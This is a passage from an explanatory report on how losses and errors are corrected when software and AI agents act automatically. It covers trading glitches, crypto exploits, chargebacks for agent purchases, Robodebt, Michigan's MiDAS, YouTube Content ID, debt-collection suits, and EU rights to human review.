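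Schapiro defended this decision, saying she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes", as quoted in Financial Planning. Cancelling the trades would have taken money from people who had traded with Knight at the prices on offer. It also wouldn't have helped everyone Knight's orders had harmed. The SEC found that some other traders had received worse prices because of the orders, and these traders weren't entitled to have their trades cancelled just because Knight had made a mistake.

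Knight knew within hours that it would bear nearly all of its loss, while Quoine and B2C2 waited almost three years to learn which of them would bear theirs. Fixed thresholds also give other firms a strong reason to test their software. But Knight could pay only because investors put in $400 million within days. If a firm can't pay, its clearing firm or the clearing house, which guarantee trades, may have to cover the loss.

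The SEC also punished Knight for its lack of controls. A 2010 rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any system that would stop the orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under that rule.

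AI agents could use the same approach on a marketplace whose operator knows its members and can hold their payments for a while. This approach is much harder to copy where strangers trade without an operator.

### Rewriting the Ethereum ledger

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that automatically carries out the terms of a deal. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, and normally nobody can remove an entry. The DAO, launched in 2016 on the Ethereum blockchain, was an investment fund run by smart contracts. Dhanoa reports that it raised more than $160 million from over 10,000 people and held about 15 percent of all ether, Ethereum's currency.

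One of the fund's creators publicly described a weakness in such contracts and announced that none of the fund's money was at risk. Less than a week later, an attacker used the weakness to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The fund's program sent money to a departing investor before reducing the investor's balance. If the investor was another program, it could request a second payment as soon as it received the first. The balance had not yet been reduced, so the fund paid again, and this could repeat many times.

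The fund's rules stopped the attacker from spending the ether for about four weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of its software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted it on 20 July 2016. No court ordered the change, and the attacker had no hearing. Someone claiming to be the attacker had argued in an open letter that the code permitted the withdrawals and that taking the ether back would be theft.

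Some users refused to switch and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. The attacker's ether remained on that ledger, where it was worth much less.

The rewrite shows that people can reverse even a "final" entry if enough of them agree. But they agreed because the theft affected a large share of the currency and the delay gave them time. They are unlikely to do the same for a woman who bought the wrong plane ticket. Smaller networks can sometimes act for smaller sums. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* mentions that Gnosis Chain made a similar change to recover $9 million after a hack.

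### Code that nobody can alter

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix users' cryptocurrency so outsiders can't easily see where it came from. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from using it, and six users sued.

In 2020, the developers gave up the power to change the main contracts. The sanctions law required that any blocked "property" belong to a foreign person or organisation. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these contracts did not meet this requirement, because nobody could own something that nobody could control or keep others from using. The court noted that the contracts kept working despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

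The ruling interpreted one statute, so it does not prevent courts from ordering refunds. A judge could still order a thief who had used Tornado Cash to repay the victim. But the judge couldn't get the money back by ordering a change to the program, because no one could change it. The people who run Ethereum could in theory agree to override the code, as they did in 2016, but they are spread across many countries and a court would struggle to compel them.

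A company that lets an AI agent trade through such a program must therefore either catch the agent's mistakes beforehand or rely on the goodwill of whoever gains from them.

### Eisenberg's $110 million loan

Mango Markets was a trading platform run by smart contracts. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to trade with himself in contracts linked to MNGO, the platform's token. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, whose prices Mango's software used to value his position. The price jumped, which raised the apparent value of his collateral, and the software let him borrow about $110 million of other users' money against it. The price then collapsed, leaving the collateral worth far less than the loan.

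The software had worked as designed and could not recover the money, but Eisenberg could return it, and he negotiated a deal. Cointelegraph's *CFTC files suit against Avraham Eisenberg for market manipulation in Mango exploit* describes the deal as a "white hat" bug bounty, a reward companies pay people for reporting security flaws. Mango's token holders voted to let him keep part of the money, and he returned about $67 million without a court order. Mango Labs, a company connected with the platform, later sued him for the roughly $47 million he kept, arguing that the deal had been made under duress.

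Prosecutors also charged him, and in 2024 a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that Judge Arun Subramanian threw out two convictions in May 2025 and acquitted him on the third charge, wire fraud. The judge threw out the first two mainly because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place, New York.

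The acquittal matters more for automated trading. Wire fraud requires a false statement, and the judge found none. The platform had no terms of service, and no evidence at trial showed that pressing "borrow" included a promise to repay. The software had also calculated the market value of Eisenberg's collateral itself, so he had not lied about it.

Prosecutors have appealed. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. They also pointed out that people controlled the software and had paused it in response to the scheme. DL News describes the acquittal as a rare win for the idea that "code is law", meaning that people may do whatever a program allows.

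That idea has limits even in this case. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the judge did not accept Mango's code as a defence for trades on other platforms, where people had not agreed to Mango's design.

Prosecutors had similar trouble in the case of two brothers accused of taking about $25 million from Ethereum traders by exploiting the traders' bots in seconds. According to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025), the jury could not agree after a three-week trial, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Criminal law is an unreliable way for victims of a badly programmed agent to recover their money.

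### How agents pay in 2026

Most people's agents will buy groceries and plane tickets, not cryptocurrency, so the way ordinary payments work matters more. The largest reported numbers come from China, where the payment company Alipay announced in 2026 that its AI payment service had handled more than 120 million transactions in one week. The service lets people order food and drink through a chatbot, so the total includes purchases that a person had requested just moments before.

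Western card networks are at an earlier stage. In March, Mastercard and Santander completed a payment that *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* (Financial IT, 2026) calls Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated banking framework. By late April, dozens of banks and other card issuers in Latin America and the Caribbean were testing such payments, according to Visa (2026). In July, Visa reported that agents had made purchases at European merchants, with more than 30 issuers involved.

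A card payment passes through the buyer's bank, the card network and the seller's bank. In a chargeback, these banks take the money back from the seller. The seller can contest this in writing, but often only after losing the money. Buyers usually have about 120 days to complain, so for months the seller can't be sure of keeping the money.

A stablecoin payment goes from one address to another, usually within seconds, and is then final. The seller avoids card fees and chargebacks. This suits agents that pay a fraction of a cent for a piece of data, because a dispute would cost far more than the purchase.

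Even after a transaction is final, the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze tokens at a particular address, and some can destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to the victim. The GENIUS Act, an American law passed in 2025, will require issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. It takes effect by 18 January 2027. A stablecoin can therefore be easier to freeze than bitcoin, which has no issuer, but someone normally has to get an order first.

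### What a chargeback covers

Visa's *Merchants Dispute Management Guidelines* sorts disputes into fixed conditions, such as fraud with a counterfeit card. These conditions fit some errors in agent transactions quite well. If a shop charges an agent twice or never sends the goods, the conditions apply just as they would if a person had placed the order.

Chargebacks are poorly suited to cases where the agent had permission to pay but bought the wrong thing. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter by an AI agent company, uses the example of an agent that books the wrong flight within its spending limit. The card was valid and the airline did its job. A chargeback depends on whether the cardholder authorised the payment, and here she seems to have done so. A customer whose agent booked a flight for the wrong Friday would therefore probably lose the dispute, unless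 the airline or her bank chose to be generous.

Card networks have begun to write rules for AI agents, but these mostly cover how agents pay. Chargeflow (2026), which handles disputes for merchants, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for agents' purchases. Mastercard's public chargeback guide from May has no code for agent errors, according to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*.

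American law is no more helpful for debit cards. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, a customer who gives an agent their login details is generally presumed to have consented to the payments it makes, even if the agent does more than the customer wanted. In Britain, the Treasury closed a consultation on agent payments on 6 October and had not responded by mid-November.

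Buyers may get round the gap by filing the closest complaint available. A credit card holder who dislikes what the agent chose could report the goods as "not as agreed". A seller that had described the goods accurately would then lose money because of the buyer's agent. TinyFish expects large merchants to pass this risk to the agent platforms by contract, while small ones usually can't.

Better records would help separate the two kinds of case. Visa requires platforms to keep the cardholder's payment instructions, and to keep order confirmations for 120 days. TinyFish points out that this evidence shows what the network processed, but not how the agent interpreted the request. Google's Agent Payments Protocol partly addresses this by attaching signed records of what the user asked for and approved. A record that reads "a return flight on Friday 12 June, under $500" would show that a ticket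 for 19 June was wrong, but a request as vague as "find me a good flight" would not.

Even with good records, there could be too many chargebacks for banks to handle. In the $6 spice jar example, more than a million customers could dispute the same charge with a few taps each, or let their agents do it. The banks could handle these disputes together only if they recognised that one faulty update had caused them all. Visa also monitors the share of a merchant's payments that customers dispute, so the grocer might face penalties on top of the refunds.

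### An agent overpays 1,000 sellers

Suppose a chain of gift shops has an agent that pays its suppliers. One morning it owes 1,000 small craft sellers $40 each. A faulty update moves the decimal point, and within a minute the agent pays each of them $400. The chain has overpaid by $360,000:

1,000 × ($400 − $40) = $360,000

The chain's legal position is good. Every invoice shows $40, so it can claim restitution of the rest. The numbers that follow are invented.

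First suppose the agent paid by card, through web pages where the payer enters the amount. The bank's fraud software might have blocked such a burst of payments, but it didn't. The chain notices after an hour and writes to every seller. Seven hundred of them each refund the extra $360, so the chain recovers $252,000.

The chain then disputes the other 300 payments, using the invoices to show the amounts were wrong. As a business, it lacks some of the legal protections consumers have, but it can still use the card network's dispute process. Two hundred sellers either lose or don't reply, and the chain recovers another $72,000. The other 100 show that an authorised agent entered $400, and their banks persuade the network to let the sellers keep the money.

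That leaves $36,000, split into 100 claims of $360. The chain could take each seller to small claims court and would probably win most of the cases, but each case may not be worth a day of someone's time.

If the agent had paid in stablecoins, the chain would send the same letters and 700 sellers would again issue refunds, but the chain couldn't use chargebacks to recover the money from the other 300. It would ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the tokens, but the issuer would be unlikely to do so at a customer's request, because the sellers aren't thieves and some may have a valid defense.

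The chain has to go to court instead. By the time a judge grants an order, the sellers have moved or exchanged some of the tokens, and only $60,000 of the $108,000 is still at addresses the issuer can freeze. The sellers holding that $60,000 then agree to repay it. If the lawyers cost $25,000, the chain recovers $35,000 after legal fees.

| | Card | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | $360,000 | $360,000 |
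| Refunded on request | $252,000 | $252,000 |
| Recovered by chargeback | $72,000 | $0 |
| Recovered through a court, after legal costs | $0 | $35,000 |
| Still missing | $36,000 | $73,000 |

The real difference could be larger. Sellers know that the chain can dispute a card payment but needs a judge to recover stablecoins. A chargeback may also cost them a fee, so sellers paid by card have more reason to give a refund. If sellers paid in stablecoins had made only 500 voluntary refunds, the chain would have started its court case another $72,000 short.

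The result would also have been different if the agent had overpaid each seller by only $3, or $3,000 in total. No lawyer would have asked for a freezing order, though card disputes might still have been worthwhile if software could file them all.

The chain could have avoided most of this by making its stablecoin payments conditional. A smart contract can hold a payment for 24 hours and let the buyer cancel it, much as the delay before settlement helped the exchanges in 2010. With that hold, the chain would have recovered all $360,000 without writing to anyone. The sellers would have had to wait a day for their $40, and they would have wanted protection against buyers who cancel after receiving the goods. The contract could release the money early once a courier confirms delivery, or send a disputed payment to an arbitrator.

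A seller that delivers data instantly has less reason to accept such a hold, because the buyer's agent could copy the data and then cancel. The buyer is safer with a low spending cap for those purchases. If the chain had limited its agent to $50 per supplier, the software would have rejected all 1,000 payments.

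## Can people contest automated enforcement in practice?

In automated enforcement, software detects a breach and imposes the consequence without a person deciding the case. The gift shop chain in the previous section knew its money was gone and had staff to try to recover it, but people facing automated enforcement often have neither advantage. They get a demand or a court summons, and if they don't answer in time, the other side usually wins.

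A right to appeal corrects only the mistakes that people appeal. Suppose software wrongly accuses 10,000 people, 5 percent of them appeal, and 80 percent of those win. The appeals correct 400 mistakes:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 400

The other 9,600 people pay. If the agency counted every unappealed decision as correct, it would report an error rate of only 4 percent. One of the figures in the Eldridge case was based on the same assumption.

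Governments and companies have already automated enforcement on a large scale in Australian welfare, Michigan unemployment insurance, online copyright and American debt collection. Most of the software was much simpler than an AI agent, but the people accused usually had to respond by hand.

### How Robodebt averaged people's wages

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover benefits from people who had supposedly understated their earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what they had earned in a year. The scheme usually worked as follows:

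1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency.
2. If the figures differed, a letter asked the person to explain, normally through a website.
3. If the person didn't reply or couldn't supply details such as payslips, the software spread the income evenly over the period. For a full year, it divided the total by 26.
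4. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, and the government demanded the difference.

Suppose a student earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, or $20,800 in total. She has no work in the other 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $550 in each. To simplify the rules, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of $4,550:

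$20,800 / 26 = $800 average earnings per fortnight

($800 − $100) × 0.5 = $350 supposed overpayment per fortnight

$350 × 13 = $4,550

The debt exists only because the software assigned half her wages to months when she had no work. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year, but many people who claim benefits have irregular work. An expert who examined averaging for the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

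Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpayments back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA. Some people therefore had to produce payslips from employers they had left years before. The inquiry found that many recipients had neither the means nor the ability to do this through an online system, as quoted in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Knowledge (XXG).

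An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

### Four years to stop one calculation

Some of these people contested their debts and won, but the share who contested is unclear. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same problem were unlikely to hear about the ruling.

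In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government recalculated the debt as zero, and her case ended without a ruling on averaging. A defendant who faces thousands of similar claims can use this tactic repeatedly, because giving up one debt is much cheaper than risking a judgment about all of them.

The tactic finally failed with Deanna Amato, who had learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. Both women had help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared that averaging had not been enough to establish the debt. That month the government also stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the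 Robodebt Scheme.

The commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It also criticised the Ombudsman's office, which is supposed to investigate complaints about the government. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

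Some people with averaged debts had probably been overpaid. The government cancelled everyone's averaged debts, so the share who owed nothing remains unclear. But the calculation was unlawful in every case, and stopping it took more than four years of complaints, appeals and lawsuits.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan began using MiDAS, its $47 million unemployment insurance system, to determine automatically that people had committed fraud. The system also searched claims from the previous six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

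A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a person's earnings over a three-month period, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden wages. The system then sent the person multiple-choice questions, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could automatically find them guilty of fraud.

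Michigan law added a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. A person who had received $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 plus interest without any official having looked at the case.

The agency later re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the automated system had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the re-examined cases, or 93 percent, were not fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in a later batch of about 28,000 cases, the agency was reversing 47.5 percent of those it reviewed. The batches contained different cases, so neither figure is the error rate for the whole system. Some people the agency cleared of fraud may still have received too much in benefits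 because of an honest mistake.

By August 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency had finished reviewing 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and was refunding $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Refunds could not fully compensate someone who had gone bankrupt or lost a home in the meantime.

People who wanted compensation had to sue. The main class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The plaintiffs said the state had taken wages and tax refunds without due process (State of Michigan, 2022). The state argued that they had filed too late and that it could not owe damages for violating its own constitution. The parties settled for $20 million only after the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled on the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022.

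A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases. The plaintiffs were to receive more than the state had wrongly taken (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). But the class included only about 3,200 people, according to Bridge Michigan. The agency had first estimated that MiDAS had affected more than 40,000 people (MIRS, 2024, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*), so the settlement reached at most about 8 percent of them. The court's ruling on deadlines probably explains part of the gap.

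Four claimants separately sued the contractors behind MiDAS and settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Before any legal fees, that is $45,000 each, compared with an average of $6,250 in the class action. People who could sustain their own lawsuit seem to have done better than those who depended on the class action.

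### 2.5 billion copyright claims a year

American copyright law protects an online platform from liability for its users' uploads if it removes material promptly after a copyright owner complains. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform then normally restores the material unless the owner sues within 10 to 14 business days. Removing first is safer for the platform because it may have to pay damages if it leaves up an unlawful video, whereas removing a lawful one risks annoying one user.

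YouTube also has a private system called Content ID. A film studio or record label supplies a copy of its work, and software compares every new video with it. If they match, YouTube blocks the video, tracks its audience or gives its advertising revenue to the company, depending on what the company chose in advance. Companies choose the revenue more than 90 percent of the time.

YouTube's Content ID made about 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025 on behalf of 4,454 companies and other rights holders, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 0.51 percent of the claims, or about 12.8 million, and won 67 percent of those disputes.

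The company that made the claim is the first to judge the dispute. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that an uploader counts as winning if the company releases the claim or doesn't answer within 30 days. Uploaders may therefore have won many of the 8.7 million successful disputes only because nobody thought the claim was worth defending. Companies may also have been wrong to reject some disputes, since uploaders who appealed a rejection won 75 percent of the time.

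Appealing is risky, though, because a company that still disagrees has to file a formal removal request, which can put a "strike" on the uploader's channel, and three strikes can end the channel. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where YouTube restores the video unless the claimant goes to court. Fewer than 1 percent of those led to a lawsuit, which is less than one lawsuit for every 23 million claims. Content ID was in no danger of overloading the courts, because hardly any of its disputes reached them.

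Nobody can calculate the error rate from disputes alone. The 8.7 million successful disputes would mean an error rate of about 0.35 percent if uploaders contested every wrong claim, and about 3.5 percent if they contested only one in ten. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, tested the system by uploading several thousand videos privately. They found the matching technology advanced and saw more of a problem in the institutional arrangements around it. For example, software can correctly recognise a recording of Bach on behalf of a company that has no right to the music.

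Abuse is more common on the public form that any copyright owner can use to ask YouTube to remove a video. In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6 percent of these requests to be likely false claims of ownership. Uploaders contested 9.9 percent of the resulting removals, a far higher share than of Content ID claims. People may be more willing to contest the loss of a whole video than the loss of its advertising revenue.

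In October 2026, Media Nov Records used an automated tool to make a copyright claim on Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube took down the video and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). In *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026), Shokin says she couldn't reach a human being. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from Gault's publication. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but few people can get a reporter to contact a company for them.

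Copyright owners asked Google to remove over 5 billion web addresses from its search results in 2025, or nearly 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Google removed about 54 percent. Another 35 percent were not yet in its index, partly because the senders' software tries to predict the addresses that pirate sites will use next. Google took no action on about 3 percent, including some requests to remove news articles and government websites. TorrentFreak finds that Google usually notices such mistakes when the site is well known, so small sites have less protection.

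### Debt suits that nobody answers

American debt collectors file lawsuits in bulk, and they don't need advanced technology to win most of them. Courts recorded about 2 million debt suits in 2022, but gaps in the data mean the true number may be as high as 4.7 million (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2024). Up to 82 percent end in a default judgment (The Pew Charitable Trusts, *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data*, 2022). Minnesota's district courts reached that level (Legal Services State Support, *MSBA's Access to Justice Committee Issues In-Depth Report on Debt Collection*, 2023). In Oregon, where these suits made up 52 percent of civil cases, the Debt Collection Lab found that fewer than 4 percent of defendants filed an answer.

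Some defendants never learn about the suit, perhaps because the papers went to an old address. Others don't recognise the company suing them, because many collectors buy old debts from the original lenders and in many states don't have to say whom they bought a debt from. The Journalist's Resource explains that defendants who want to fight may need to file a formal written answer by a tight deadline, sometimes for a fee of hundreds of dollars. Fewer than 4 percent have a lawyer. Some defendants probably know they owe the money and see no point in answering.

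A collector with a judgment can take money from the defendant's wages or bank account. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a Michigan woman who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks because of a five-year-old utility bill she hadn't known about.

Judges don't always reject unsupported claims when the defendant is absent. Connecticut has required debt buyers to provide better evidence since 2011, but researchers who selected 88 debt buyers' suits from 2021 and 2022 found that none met all the requirements. The debt buyer still won a default judgment in most of them. The defendants may have owed the money, but these courts were not applying their own safeguard.

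These suits were filling courts long before chatbots, and rising household debt explains at least some of the recent growth. St. Louis County had 98 percent more of them in 2025 than in 2019. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts told The Journalist's Resource that AI probably makes it easier to file large numbers of suits.

### Who forced the corrections

| | Volume | Evidence of error | Share who contested | Time until correction | Who forced it |
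|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people | Averaging was unlawful | Unclear | About 4 years to stop it | A litigant with legal aid, then a class action |
| MiDAS | 62,784 cases | 93% of one reviewed batch, 47.5% of another | Unclear | 2 to 4 years for most reviews, 10 for compensation | Lawsuits and official reviews |
| Content ID | 2.5 billion claims in 2025 | Uploaders won 67% of disputes | 0.51% | Up to 30 days for the first reply | Individual uploaders |
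| Debt suits | 2 million or more in 2022 | None of 88 Connecticut suits had complete papers | Under 4% in Oregon | Often never | Legislatures, in some states |

Individual challenges worked best in Content ID, although only one claim in 200 was challenged. Once an uploader objects, the company claiming the content has to respond or lose its claim. In the other systems, the accused person was the one who stayed silent. The rule about who loses by staying silent may therefore matter more than the number of appeal stages.

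Where accused people lost if they did not respond, individual appeals did little to protect anyone else. Carney's ruling corrected one person's debt, but the method of calculating debts continued until the concession in Amato's case ended it.

### The case for automation

Officials also make mistakes, and automation can reduce them. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13 percent of manual claims and 0.54 percent of automated ones. This comparison may not be fair, since people probably handle the harder cases, such as a short clip in a review.

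Courts can also use software to check claims. Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on AI that helps staff examine documents in debt cases. In preliminary tests, staff made 53 percent fewer errors with its help and spent 33 percent less time. At that speed they could check about one and a half times as many cases, but St. Louis County's debt suits have grown by more than that since 2019.

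Consistency also makes a mistake easier to correct once someone has found it. Robodebt's software made the same mistake every time, which let the mistake reach hundreds of thousands of people but also let the government identify the affected debts and cancel them together. If 1,000 officials had each estimated people's earnings in their own way, a court could not have dealt with all the debts at once.

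Officials can catch the software's mistakes only if they have time to review each decision.

### Human review in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law permits with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human look at the case.

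Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application because it wrongly matched her to someone with a similar name. She can ask for a person to review the decision, request her data, and have the mistake corrected.

The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, because one company could calculate a credit score and an employee at another could formally reject everyone with a low score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Companies still have some room to argue that their staff make the real decisions. People also have to know that software was involved before they can use the right, and it only entitles them to a review, which may not change the outcome.

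The Digital Services Act lets users complain free of charge to a platform that has removed their post or account, and staff must supervise decisions on these complaints. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions this way in the act's first two years and that platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. That is far more than any court could have reversed.

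The figure doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the other 115 million complaints. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each complaint, reviewing all 165 million would take 5.5 million hours. That is two years of full-time work for about 1,700 people, if each works 1,600 hours a year. The largest platforms could afford this, but a reviewer who can spot an obvious mistake in two minutes would probably need longer for a complicated one.

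A user who disagrees with the result can go to an independent out-of-court dispute body. National regulators certify these bodies, which charge users little or nothing and get most of their money from the platforms. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, states in its notice *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026) that the bodies' decisions are not binding. A platform has to cooperate in good faith, but it can keep the post down even if the decision favors the user.

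These bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and other platforms in the first half of 2025, according to Agence Europe. If platforms upheld contested decisions at the average rate for the two years, they upheld about 29 million in those six months, and about one in 16,000 of those went on to an independent review.

Appeals Centre Europe, the largest of the bodies that have published figures, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which more than 3,300 were within its scope. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six platforms that the centre covered in the following year, including Facebook and YouTube. People could challenge a removal or suspension only if it was less than six months old.

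A dispute body can't review a removed post without seeing it, and the platform may have the only copy. The Sun (Malaysia) reports that the Appeals Centre complained that platforms were slow to provide information and that YouTube was the worst, a criticism YouTube rejected. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, uses 2025 data from several bodies and also finds that weak participation and information-sharing by platforms limit the system. Some of the researchers work for a dispute body and so have an interest in its growth, but these bodies do need evidence from platforms to review cases.

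In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) calls the new right revolutionary, though he has a stake in it as head of the Appeals Centre. The right is a large improvement for someone whose only alternative was to sue. So few people use it that it can't yet put much pressure on platforms to make fewer mistakes, but the internal complaints might, since each one takes the platform time to handle.

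### AI agents that contest every decision

An AI agent could remove many of the reasons people don't appeal. It could notice a message in a forgotten account, write the formal answer to a debt suit and file it on time. It could see from bank records that the student in the Robodebt example had earned nothing in the fortnights when she received benefits.

Tom Loosemore, a British digital services consultant, asked an AI agent whether his home was in the right band for council tax, a local tax based on property values. According to Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the agent found that all his neighbours were in a lower band and offered to continue. He stopped it there, but estimates that it could have collected evidence and submitted an appeal for about 12 pence. He expects agents to treat every appeal as just another step, and notes that British benefit appeals have risen by over 60 percent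 since the first AI tools for them appeared in 2022. As with the German social courts, an increase in refusals could explain part of the rise.

Suppose a benefits agency sends 100,000 automated demands a year, each for $2,000, and 30,000 of them are wrong. A tribunal can decide 5,000 appeals a year. The table shows what might happen if people contest demands without agents, if their agents check whether a demand is wrong before contesting it, and if their agents contest nearly every demand.

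| Who contests | Wrong demands contested | Correct demands contested | Total appeals | Years of work for the tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by hand | 5% | 1% | 2,200 | 0.4 |
| Agents that check first | 90% | 5% | 30,500 | 6.1 |
| Agents that contest nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 90,000 | 18 |

Even careful agents would file enough appeals in one year to occupy the tribunal for six, and nearly all of those appeals would be justified. If people must pay while they wait, many would be little better off than before. If the agency can't collect until the appeal ends, the agency bears the delay, which it could prevent by sending fewer wrong demands. But then everyone who does owe money would also have a reason to appeal, and an agent would make appealing almost free.

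Being contested more often would make wrong demands less profitable, though perhaps not enough to stop them. Suppose each demand costs $10 to send, each appeal costs the agency $400 in staff time, and people win 80 percent of their appeals against wrong demands. When 5 percent of wrong demands are contested, the agency gains an average of $1,890 from each one. When 90 percent are, it still gains $190:

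(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × $2,000 − 0.9 × $400 − $10 = $190

If the agency also had to pay $300 to everyone who won, it would lose $26 on each wrong demand. An agency under pressure to show savings would then have a financial reason to check its software before sending demands. This would help people without an agent more than any number of other people's appeals would.

The tribunal could also decide a random sample of 200 appeals instead of hearing the same argument 27,000 times. If most of the sampled appeals succeeded because of the same faulty calculation, it could suspend every demand that used that calculation. Agents would help by filing quickly and stating the same ground in the same form. With an error rate like the 93 percent in the first Michigan review, even a sample of 50 would have revealed the problem within weeks. But the tribunal would need the power to suspend a whole method, which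 Carney did not have when he ruled on averaging.

In debt cases, filing an answer might often end the dispute. If 70 percent of 2 million suits end in default and agents answered half of those, courts would have another 700,000 contested cases. Many debt buyers would probably drop a $900 claim once they had to produce a chain of documents they don't have, as many companies drop Content ID claims after a dispute. Other debt buyers would use AI to assemble the documents, and defendants who did owe the money would only delay the outcome.

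Companies could respond to agents on YouTube in the same way. They now lose many disputes because they don't answer, but software could reject every dispute within seconds. The uploader's agent could appeal just as quickly, and the company's software could then file a removal request that puts the channel at risk. An agent can't sensibly decide by itself whether a wedding singer should risk her channel over one song, so she would still have to make that decision, even with an agent handling her disputes.

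## Can those responsible for an agent be found and made to pay?

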